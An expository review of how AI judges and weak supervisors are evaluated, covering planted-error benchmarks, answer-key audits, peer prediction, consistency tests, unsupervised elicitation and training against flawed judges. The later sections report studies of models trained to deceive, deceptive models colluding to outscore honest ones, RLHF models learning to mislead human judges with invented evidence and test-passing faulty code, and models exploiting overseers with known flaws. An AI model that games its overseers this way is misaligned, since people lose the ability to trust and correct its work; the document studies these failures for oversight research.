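Rejecting a bad solution is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Suppose a proof has a wrong sign in step 3, but a judge rejects it because of step 7, which is correct. The judge has missed the real error and would still reject the proof after step 3 was fixed. Researchers can notice this only if they know where the error is.

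Researchers can plant errors or have experts document existing ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from their experiments on confirmation bias, uses both methods across five datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 added an error to an expert's solution, and the researchers checked it |
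| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 difficult science questions | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts made most of them subtler |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4 made the errors while answering, and clinicians described them |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers, and experts reviewed every sentence |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put a bug into about half of the programs |

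The researchers asked five AI models to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, to identify the error. One of the five, a version of Claude Sonnet, then compared all their descriptions with the experts' notes. This showed two differences between the models that their verdicts alone would not have shown. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o gave about as many right verdicts as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, but it was much worse at identifying the errors. On the Lojban arguments, all the models were similarly good at telling correct sentences from flawed ones, but o3-mini was clearly better than three of the others at explaining what was wrong.

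Human experts also rejected flawed work without naming the recorded error. The table gives their results on four of the tasks. The surgery figures are for a majority vote of three clinicians.

| What the experts judged | Flawed items they rejected | Flawed items on which they named the recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 59% |
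| Sentences about surgery | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

On about a third of the flawed arguments about programs, the expert correctly rejected the argument but gave a different reason from the one on record. Some of these reasons may be sound, because an argument can have two flaws, and an AI model can fail to match two very different descriptions of the same flaw. Even when given both the correct and the flawed solution, an AI model asked to find the first error agreed with the record only 74% of the time on GPQA, compared with 93% on TheoremQA. A failure to match the record is therefore stronger evidence of a missed error on some datasets than on others.

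AI often gives bad reasons for correct verdicts. GPT-4 wrote an argument for the correct verdict on each of the 648 programs, and programmers found something wrong with 323 of these arguments. A benchmark that checked only the verdicts would have passed all 648. When the researchers collected arguments that correctly stated whether a program worked but misdescribed why, the human experts named the recorded mistake in only 26% of them.

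Nearly all the models beat a single clinician on the medical questions, both at verdicts and at naming errors, but every model fell well short of the expert on Lojban. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a panel of clinicians might have reversed the medical result.

If a judge misses a planted error, the judge is at fault, since somebody already knows that the error is there. But the share of planted errors that a judge catches may be a poor guide to ordinary work. A bug that GPT-4 added on request may be easier or harder to find than one it makes by accident. Judges may also search harder when they expect errors. Partway through the medical study, the researchers told the clinicians that the model had got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). That change may have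 come from differences in the later questions, and the other clinicians' answers did not detectably change. *DeepFact* avoided prompting a harder search by hiding its known claims among ordinary ones.

The medical questions also show that the answer key itself can be disputed. Two clinicians answered each question, spending a median of 29 minutes on it with internet access, and on 97 of the 319 questions neither chose the key's answer. Recchia and colleagues give three possible explanations: the questions may have been too hard for both clinicians, the key may have been wrong, or doctors used to British practice may have disagreed with an American exam. They marked the 97 questions as unreliable and left them out of the results.

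### How hard questions collect wrong answers

The researchers had deliberately chosen medical questions that GPT-4 mostly failed. This is a common way to make a benchmark difficult, but it also selects for any questions whose answer key is wrong.

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions with answer keys, and 50 of the keys are wrong. A good model answers 90% of the other 950 questions correctly, so it fails 95. Assuming it never makes the same mistake as the question's author, it is also marked wrong on all 50 questions with wrong keys. If the benchmark keeps only the questions that the model failed, 50 of the remaining 145 have wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%.

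*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects, chosen using a filter of this kind. A question went forward to human review only if leading AI models had failed it. The paper puts the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found a higher figure in 2025 when it used human and AI review to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Published evidence directly conflicted with about 29% of them. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. A conflict with a published paper doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because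 the paper may be wrong or specialists may disagree. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

A team at the Chinese company Alibaba then reviewed the whole exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check each question and answer, and also had several AI models attempt every question eight times. They sorted the questions into three groups:

- They kept 668 as they were.
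- They corrected 1,143, after two teams of experts had independently proposed repairs. Some of these corrections changed only the worked explanation, which does not affect a model's score.
- They left 689 as uncertain and recorded the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

In one computing question, one copy of an AI model proposes words and a second copy of the same model accepts or rejects them. The answer key put the expected acceptance rate below 100% because hardware introduces tiny rounding differences. The reviewers changed the answer to exactly 100% because the question was about the theory of the method, in which identical models always agree.

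The 689 uncertain questions include some that experts disagree on, some that depend on unstated assumptions and some outside the reviewers' expertise. Reviewers with the right expertise could settle the last group, but questions with unstated assumptions need rewriting. The label "uncertain" therefore covers both questions that had weak judges and questions that are unverifiable, though the notes attached to each question should help to separate them.

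After the corrections, models scored roughly 8 to 11 percentage points higher on the whole exam. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. The reviewers had used models' answers to help find faults and propose corrections, so the new key may favour the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues limited this risk by leaving the final decision to experts and not treating agreement among models as proof.

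### Auditing the questions that a model failed

A Yale-led audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), examined physics in more detail, starting with the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed 98 of them on every attempt. Physics PhD students concluded that the question or its recorded answer was at fault in 86 of those cases, the automatic grader in four, and the model in only eight.

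The category of faulty questions and answers combines wrong keys with indeterminate questions. Examples from the physics benchmarks in the audit show the difference:

- **The key is wrong.** A question about the angles between stars asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄). A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, but the recorded answer was −√2. Its author had made a slip in the last line of arithmetic, and the right answer is 2 − √2.
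- **More than one answer is acceptable.** A question about a magnetic material asks for its lowest energy without saying which of two common conventions to use. The two energies differ by a factor of four.
- **No answer is correct.** A multiple-choice question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but gives neither a distance nor a speed.

All three questions would look the same in the scores, since even a perfect physicist would lose the mark or have to guess, but they need different repairs. A stronger judge can correct the star question from the information given, but only each question's author can say which convention they intended in the second or supply the missing distance in the third.

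The auditors' judgments could also be wrong. Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24, which a third settled. Even if the third reviewer had wrongly blamed the question or key in all 24 cases, 62 of the 98 failures would still be attributed to them. The reviewers had also seen a preliminary AI-written review of each case, which may have influenced them in the same direction.

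The effect on the model's score is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47% on the original 202 questions and 79% on the 116 that remained after the audit. That is roughly 95 right answers before and 91 after, so the percentage rose almost entirely because the auditors removed 86 questions that the model had failed. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the auditors checked only the questions the model had failed. A faulty question stayed in and counted as a success if the model had made the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

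Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and liquids, gives a fairer comparison because the experts checked every question, whether or not the model had passed it. They repaired 29 questions and removed only one, and the model's score rose from 61% to 87% under the same grading method. Some repairs also supplied an assumption that the model might previously have guessed wrongly, but a question that depends on such a guess does not measure knowledge of physics.

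### When the model is right and the experts are wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and most of the answers were numbers that nobody could guess. The strongest AI agent tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access and tools for running programs, solved 49 of the 50.

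Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers did not match the physicists' solutions. When the researchers and physicists rechecked the solutions, they found subtle errors, and every corrected answer matched Astra's. The physicists may have known Astra's answer when they rechecked their work, but it is hard to make a long calculation produce a particular decimal just by wanting it to.

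The experts had supplied the ground truth for this test, but on those problems they were weaker judges than the model they were testing. If they had trusted their first solutions, the model's remaining errors would have looked like a limit on its ability.

With the corrected key, the results resemble the first row of the invented table. The weakest agent solved 21 problems, and successively stronger agents solved 27, 34, 46 and 49. These agents were solving problems instead of judging other people's answers, but the same inference applies. Nearly all the problems were sound, and the weaker agents failed because they lacked the ability to solve them.

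The one problem that Astra failed is less clear, because a solver who takes the wording literally may have done nothing wrong. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The intended solution depends on a play on the question's wording, and no other agent found it either. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often have to make sense of imprecise data.

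### What a plateau can prove

When errors fall as the judge improves, weak judging caused at least as many errors as the improvement removed. In the invented table, the novice disagrees with a faulty key on 42% of questions and the best judge on 10%, so at least 32 percentage points came from the novice's lack of skill. The remaining 10 points may also come from weak judging. If those questions are like the grains of rice in World C, a judge who counted the grains would remove those disagreements too.

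A plateau therefore shows only that the kind of strength the researchers added did not help over the range they tried. A larger model may be no better at checking a calculation unaided, but even a small model would get it right with a calculator. Researchers who reach a plateau can add something different, such as a tool, a measurement or another day of work, and see whether errors fall again. They can also read the remaining questions, as the physics auditors did.

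Judges trained on much the same text may also level off together, which could partly explain why Kohli's nine AI models shared so many errors. Chandra and colleagues found that agents scored almost the same without web access, and infer that the models had memorised large parts of the physics literature.

A model that has memorised a paper can still misapply it. One of the 50 problems required adapting the equations in a published paper from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google, and GLM 5.3, an open model from China, both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. If they had judged a correct solution, both might have rejected it because of the same error.

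Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved the problem correctly, so in this case a plateau among the weaker models would have ended when stronger ones arrived. If the published paper had contained the error, the plateau might have continued. Every model that relied on the paper, however capable, could have stopped at the same point until one rederived the equations from scratch.

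## Scoring answers without an answer key

Sandwiching experiments, planted errors and audits of answer keys all need someone who can establish the right answer. When nobody can, researchers can still study how answers relate to one another. In peer prediction, an answer scores well if it helps predict other people's answers to the same question. Consistency tests check whether a model's answers contradict each other. Unsupervised elicitation searches for the set of labels that fit together best and treats them as the answers.

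### Peer prediction

Peer prediction began as a way to get honest answers from survey respondents and crowdworkers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times has it turned when it gets back to where it started? The answer is four, because travelling around the circle adds one turn to the obvious three. The puzzle appeared in an American college entrance exam in 1982, and the examiners got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is four can guess that others will say three, but someone who says three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. A person who can't do the geometry could therefore identify the better of two solvers by asking each to predict the other's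 answer.

This fails if people lie, so the published method doesn't ask participants for predictions. Instead, a separate AI model called the *expert* predicts each participant's answer twice, once after seeing another participant's answer and once without it. Ana's score for helping to predict Ben is:

score = log P(Ben's answer, given Ana's answer) − log P(Ben's answer)

A participant's total is the sum of these scores over all the other participants and all the experts. Despite the name, an expert can be much weaker than the participants and doesn't need to know the right answer.

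In World A, for example, raters are right on 85% of yes/no items. Before seeing Ana's answer, the expert gives Ben a 50% chance of saying yes. If Ana says yes, the expert raises this to 74.5%, because two raters agree that often. With base-2 logarithms, Ana gains 0.58 points if Ben agrees with her and loses 0.97 if he doesn't.

| What Ana does | How often Ben agrees | Ana's average score |
|---|---|---|
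| Says what she believes | 74.5% | +0.18 |
| Answers at random | 50% | −0.20 |
| Says the opposite of what she believes | 25.5% | −0.58 |

Ana earns more by telling the truth here only because Ben is honest. If Ben says the opposite of what he believes, Ana will match him on 74.5% of items by doing the same. She will earn 0.18 by lying and lose 0.58 by telling the truth.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if the participants and experts all start with the same expectations about how people will answer, honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change their behaviour. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, although coordinated lying can give an equal one. People and models rarely share expectations, so a second theorem allows expectations to differ, provided that the participants and experts are numerous and come from the same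 varied population. A participant then can't tailor a lie to a particular listener. Neither theorem covers a group that colludes.

"Honest" in these theorems means that participants report what they believe. Someone who sincerely answers three to the puzzle is being honest.

### What a weak expert detected

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions whose known answers they withheld from the scoring. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they had four copies of the original model answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on direct ratings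 from a 7-billion-parameter judge did.

Small experts were also surprisingly good at telling honest copies of a model from deceptive ones. AI judges that rated the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to work better as the size gap grew, including when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. The less a juror can work out alone, the more they rely on an informant's testimony, so an honest informant helps more and a dishonest one does more harm. The same trend appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to lie.

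The trend was uneven, however. When two copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher 78.5% of the time. The rate was 44.3%, below chance, for an expert with 3 billion parameters and 74.1% for one with 7 billion.

Finding the liar is also easier than finding the right answer. Across individual questions, peer prediction scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 for the best expert (0.5 billion parameters) and at −0.16 for the largest (7 billion). Qiu and colleagues point out that even good scores correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, but this doesn't explain the negative correlation. When a model with 7 billion parameters judged the answers directly, its ratings correlated with correctness at 0.24.

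The scores matched accuracy better when Qiu and colleagues averaged them by subject. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that participants' expectations differ less in the sciences. If so, the method is least reliable in subjects where an answer key is hardest to write.

Coordinated lying was also a problem in the experiments. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants scored higher when only one was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three. A developer who doesn't know how many of the models are honest can't tell from the scores alone whether the higher-scoring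 models are the honest ones.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) uses a related score, based on how much information two responses share. Its measure of success is how often the method ranks a pair of faithful responses above a pair that includes a problematic one. Chance would give 50%. When the researchers altered responses to fool the evaluator, their method stayed above 70%, while AI judges fell to between 54% and 67%.

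### When a model contradicts itself

A consistency test needs only one model. ACCoRD, one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, asks separate copies of a model related questions about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. One copy might estimate the probability that a future AI system will deceive its developers (A), and another the probability that it will deceive them and that they will notice within a year (A and B). The second event can't happen without the first, so the answers should satisfy:

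P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose one copy of the model gives A a 30% probability, and another gives a 40% probability that A and B both happen. Nobody knows what the future system will do, but the two answers can't both be right. If the model bet on them, it would sell for 30p a ticket that pays £1 if A happens, and buy for 40p a ticket that pays £1 if both happen. It would lose at least 10p whatever happened. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and it proves an error only if both copies understood A in the same way. If A is vague, each copy may have given a sensible answer to a different question.

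Preferences can also be tested for consistency. A diner who prefers the first soup to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first has made a mistake or changed their mind, even though no soup is objectively best. A consistency test can therefore expose a weak judge even when a question has no right answer.

Passing the consistency test proves much less than failing it. A physicist in 1880 could have given a 99% chance that light travels through the aether and a 95% chance that both light and the Earth move through it. These estimates are consistent because the second is no higher than the first, but the aether doesn't exist. A model that picked two percentages at random would pass half the time.

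Cooper and colleagues used AI models to write nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and an automated process to check them. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers also checked themselves, because a faulty constraint would penalise a model for being right. In August 2026, even the best models were well below perfect consistency. The researchers conclude that people can't, by default, trust a model's reasoning on a set of questions where its answers conflict, but they don't claim that consistent answers are true.

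Many other consistency tests use questions with known answers. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues object in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that this confuses consistency with ability. A model that solves every problem will never contradict itself, because right answers agree with each other. Its consistency on those problems reveals little about how it will behave on questions it can't solve.

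### Searching for labels that fit together

*Unsupervised elicitation* tries to draw out what a model already knows without giving it any labelled examples. The best-known method is *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced. It starts with unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and looks for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest score:

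score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first part, weighted by α, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each label after seeing the rest. If correct sums are labelled "true" and incorrect ones "false", a model can infer the rule and predict the next label confidently, which it can't do if the labels are random. But labelling everything "true" would also be perfectly predictable, so the second part penalises labels that break a simple logical rule, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be right.

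Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one that it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions that this creates, choosing the combination with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, so that the search doesn't get stuck early on, but it does so less and less often.
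5. It repeats steps 2 to 4.

Wen and colleagues then compared models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on gold labels. The two did equally well at checking maths solutions and at recognising common misconceptions. For judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, ICM's labels worked better than crowdworkers' labels. Another task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. People were weak judges of this and were right about 60% of the time, while ICM, using what the model had already learned, was right about 80% of the time, the same as with gold labels.

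ICM did no better than chance on a task that Wen and colleagues had designed to be impossible. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. Each pair had a right answer, but it depended on a private preference that the model had no way of knowing. ICM labels every item it includes, and the labels here were "true" and "false", with no option for "can't tell".

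Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of when such searches should work, and illustrate it with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Of the other 70%, who never use mayonnaise, half put mustard on burgers and, independently, half put ketchup on fries. So 35% of people choose mustard for burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries, compared with 30% who choose mayonnaise for each. But only 17.5% choose both mustard and ketchup, so the most likely combination is mayonnaise on both, and a search for coherence will select it.

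That is the best guess if the task is to guess a typical person's sauces, but if the question is which sauces are best, the search has given a definite answer to a matter of taste. The paper's guarantee also depends on how well the model's predictions match the process that produced the true answers. A misconception repeated throughout the training data could be as internally consistent as the truth.

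The risk is greatest where no agreed standard exists. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements, partly because people's moral frameworks differ, which makes it hard to construct a ground truth. Labels that are consistent with each other might then describe only one of several moral outlooks.

### Three harder tests

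*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests were too easy. In those tests, truth was usually the most noticeable difference between the claims, about half the claims were true, and every claim had a definite answer. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these properties.

In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. It labels the data repeatedly with the help of the model's own previous labels. They also tested *probes*, which read a score from the model's internal activity. Some probes learned without labels, by finding a pattern that separates a claim from its opposite. Others used *easy-to-hard generalisation*. They learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that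 the same pattern would indicate truth on harder questions.

Methods that score answers without an answer key can pick up on a feature more prominent than truth. In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and researchers added a sentence saying that a professor favoured one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

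Naturally occurring features caused more trouble. When prompted to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When prompted to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. The labels were coherent and partly right, but they measured a different property from the one requested.

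**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for malicious computer commands will usually have many safe examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods with training data in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. Only easy-to-hard generalisation, which doesn't train on this data, exceeded 75%. It reached 87% with a large model but 67% with a smaller one.

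Imbalanced training data did not always harm performance. On maths solutions, two kinds of probe did as well or better when every training example was wrong, which surprised the researchers, but much worse when every example was right. A developer without labels won't know whether the data contain mostly right or mostly wrong answers.

**Questions without a right answer.** The third test mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in the middle to opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this with *relative confidence*:

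relative confidence = ½ × variance of maths scores / variance of all scores

Here the two kinds of claim count equally in the variance of all scores. Suppose a method scores correct maths solutions 1, incorrect ones 0 and every political opinion 0.5. The maths scores then supply all the variance, so relative confidence is 100%. If the method instead scores half the opinions 1 and half 0, relative confidence is 50%, because the opinion scores vary as much as the maths scores.

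Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. Some could rank a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, so they had captured something about mathematical truth, but they gave confident labels to the political questions with no indication that these were different.

According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, they failed in different ways. Some of the probes had learned to separate maths from politics, the most obvious division in the data but one unrelated to truth. The method that stood in for ICM labelled every politically liberal answer correct. Like the choice of mayonnaise, this is a coherent set of answers that many people would share, and the labels alone don't show that others would reject it.

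For comparison, the researchers also trained a probe on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for every opinion. It did well, which shows that the model's internal activity contains enough information to separate these opinions from the factual claims. But the researchers first had to label which claims had no right answer. In this dataset every opinion was political and every factual claim was mathematical, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting the subject. A harder test would mix opinions and factual claims about the same subject, such as what a gun law says and whether it is fair.

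### How far the two remedies helped

Canavan and colleagues hoped combining many probes would help, since one of them might have detected truth even if the most prominent pattern was something else. Some versions of the combined probes distinguished accuracy from political leaning, which no other method did. Those same versions failed to separate sexually explicit comments from toxic ones.

The other remedy combined unsupervised and easy-to-hard training. The unlabelled data was meant to show which patterns matter in the hard task, and the easy labels were meant to rule out patterns unrelated to truth. This sometimes helped too, but neither remedy worked reliably across the three challenges or raised relative confidence above 60% on the political questions.

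The results may even overstate how well some of the unsupervised probes work. A probe can separate true claims from false ones without indicating which group is which, and the researchers used correct labels to identify the groups. A developer without labels would have to find another way. However, the researchers did not test methods that retrain the whole model, like the one Wen and colleagues used, and some of these may be more robust.

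Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about silent failure. If a developer uses such a method to detect harm that people can't notice, nobody will have the labels that would reveal its mistakes. The developer could still test the method on opinions, or on facts that the model can't know, and see whether its confidence falls. The sun poems and political claims are early versions of this check. The check works only if researchers already know that the added questions are unanswerable, and it doesn't reveal which of the original questions are unanswerable.

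### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

When the right answer is unknown, only a consistency test can prove that a model has given a wrong one, and only if the model contradicts itself. The test can't show that a question is unanswerable. For example, someone who gives a 99% chance that a sack holds an odd number of rice grains and a 1% chance that it holds an even number is consistent but has no grounds for such confidence.

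In tests so far, unsupervised elicitation has not distinguished questions that have an agreed right answer from questions that don't. It returned labels for political opinions much as it did for maths problems.

Peer prediction comes closer to providing a warning sign. Suppose the expert knows which items in World B are soup questions. On a clear item, the expert can predict Ben's answer exactly from Ana's, so Ana earns one point. On a soup question, Ana's answer doesn't help the expert predict Ben's, so she earns zero. If everyone scores about zero on a set of questions, their answers to those questions therefore share no information.

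But everyone also scores zero on the rice questions in World C, so the warning doesn't show whether a right answer exists. The warning also fails to appear when everyone makes the same mistake. In the puzzle about roses that fade quickly, Ana's wrong answer predicts Ben's, and both can earn points.

If Ana counts the grains in World C, her score stays at zero, because her correct answer doesn't help anyone predict the others' guesses. Qiu and colleagues recognise that a participant who knows something nobody else knows has no incentive to report it. They suggest making the group large and varied, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows, but they describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. It would help if a few others had also counted the grains, but if Ana is the only one, the expert can't tell her answer from a guess.

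## What happens when models are trained on flawed judgement

In most of the experiments so far, judges assessed a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs. When a developer rewards a model for a judge's approval, the model produces more of whatever the judge approves, including wrong answers that the judge fails to catch. A judge who was good enough before training can therefore be a weak judge afterwards, even though neither the judge nor the task has changed.

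Random mistakes by raters do limited harm. If raters misjudge 15% of items at random, a model can't learn when they will be wrong, so giving the right answer remains its best way to earn approval. But if a rater tends to approve any answer that quotes statistics, the model can learn to earn approval by quoting them.

In a hypothetical example, a judge approves all of a model's right answers, 10% of its answers with an obvious error and 50% of those with a subtle error. Training the model for approval removes the obvious errors because they rarely earn a reward, but the model may replace them with either right answers or subtle errors.

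| Invented example | Before training | Obvious errors become right answers | Obvious errors become subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Answers with an obvious error | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers with a subtle error | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Answers the judge approves | 72 | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong answers the judge approves | 12 of 40 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Approval rises in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the model has improved. The judge also approves a larger share of wrong answers in both, even where training only helped. To distinguish the cases, researchers need an answer key. They can then count the right answers, or compare approval rates on only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the good case, the answers to those 20 questions had subtle errors from the start, and the judge approves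 half of them both before and after training. In the bad case, approval of the 40 wrong answers rises from 30% to 50%.

Agreement between judges can't replace the answer key. Two independent judges of this kind would disagree on half of the subtle errors, but if the model later fooled every judge every time, the judges would agree perfectly.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human judges and two open 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from QuALITY and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a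 program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two responses. There were too few human verdicts on programming to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests supplied with each problem.

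| | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first column, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

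The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question in the reading task had only two answer choices, so the model must have picked the same wrong answer both times and changed only its argument. Some of these questions may have been debatable, since the researchers always paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. But they were equally debatable before and after training, so that can't explain the rise.

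Before training, the model's arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote before training, but afterwards they could pass every test the judge thought of. This happened even where the trained model passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% before training. The later programs were also harder to read, so judges had to rely more on their own tests.

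Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The judges had not become lazier, since they spent as long or slightly longer on the trained models' outputs. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors on those outputs, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people. In the most informative check, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than training itself, therefore caused most of the damage.

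The judges were weak, but the tasks were verifiable. Several people working without a time limit had produced the reference answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had about 34 tests each. A developer with the same resources could have trained the model on those answers and tests instead of on the judges' approval. But people mostly train on approval when they have nothing better, and then they can't compare it with correct answers, which is the check that exposed the problem here.

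The study used small models from 2023 and tried only one level of judge on each task, so its percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would affect a current judge. The programming result is also partly due to the study's design, because the researchers chose a reward that resembled their judges' habits. The reward did imitate the judges fairly well, since its correlation with judges' verdicts (0.59) was close to the correlation between two judges' verdicts (0.63).

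Looking inside the model did not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. Success at detecting planted deception may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect errors that a model has learned to make convincing without anyone intending it.

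### Training against a judge with known flaws

Real judges have many flaws at once, so it is hard to tell which flaw a model is exploiting. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment in which the judges were short computer programs, each written to have one flaw.

The task is a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model gives a clue that should point to six good words and away from four bad ones. A fixed program then guesses words, from most to least similar to the clue, and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed. A flawless overseer checks every word and computes this score exactly. A *lazy* overseer skips two of the good words, a *negligent* one skips two of the bad words, and a *biased* one checks every word but halves the similarity of two bad ones.

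Ordinary training for the negligent overseer's approval produced clues that the overseer scored at 4.22 on average, although their true score was 2.78. Because this overseer overlooked faults, it rewarded bad work. The lazy overseer underrated its clues, scoring them at 2.40 when they were worth 3.06. It overlooked merits, which wastes some good work but doesn't reward bad work in the same way.

The researchers then gave the model an incentive to cheat by rewarding it for clues that its own overseer scored higher than the flawless overseer did. With the negligent overseer, the true score fell by more than a third, to 1.73, while the overseer's own score dipped only slightly, to 4.00, so anyone watching only the overseer's scores would have missed most of the decline.

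In some runs, a second model wrote critiques. Each critique claimed that the guesser would pick a particular bad word before one of the clue's intended words. The overseer only had to decide whether any critique was valid.

| Overseer | Help | True score, ordinary training | True score, with the incentive to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent | None | 2.78 | 1.73 |
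| Negligent | Critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased | None | 2.69 | 1.46 |
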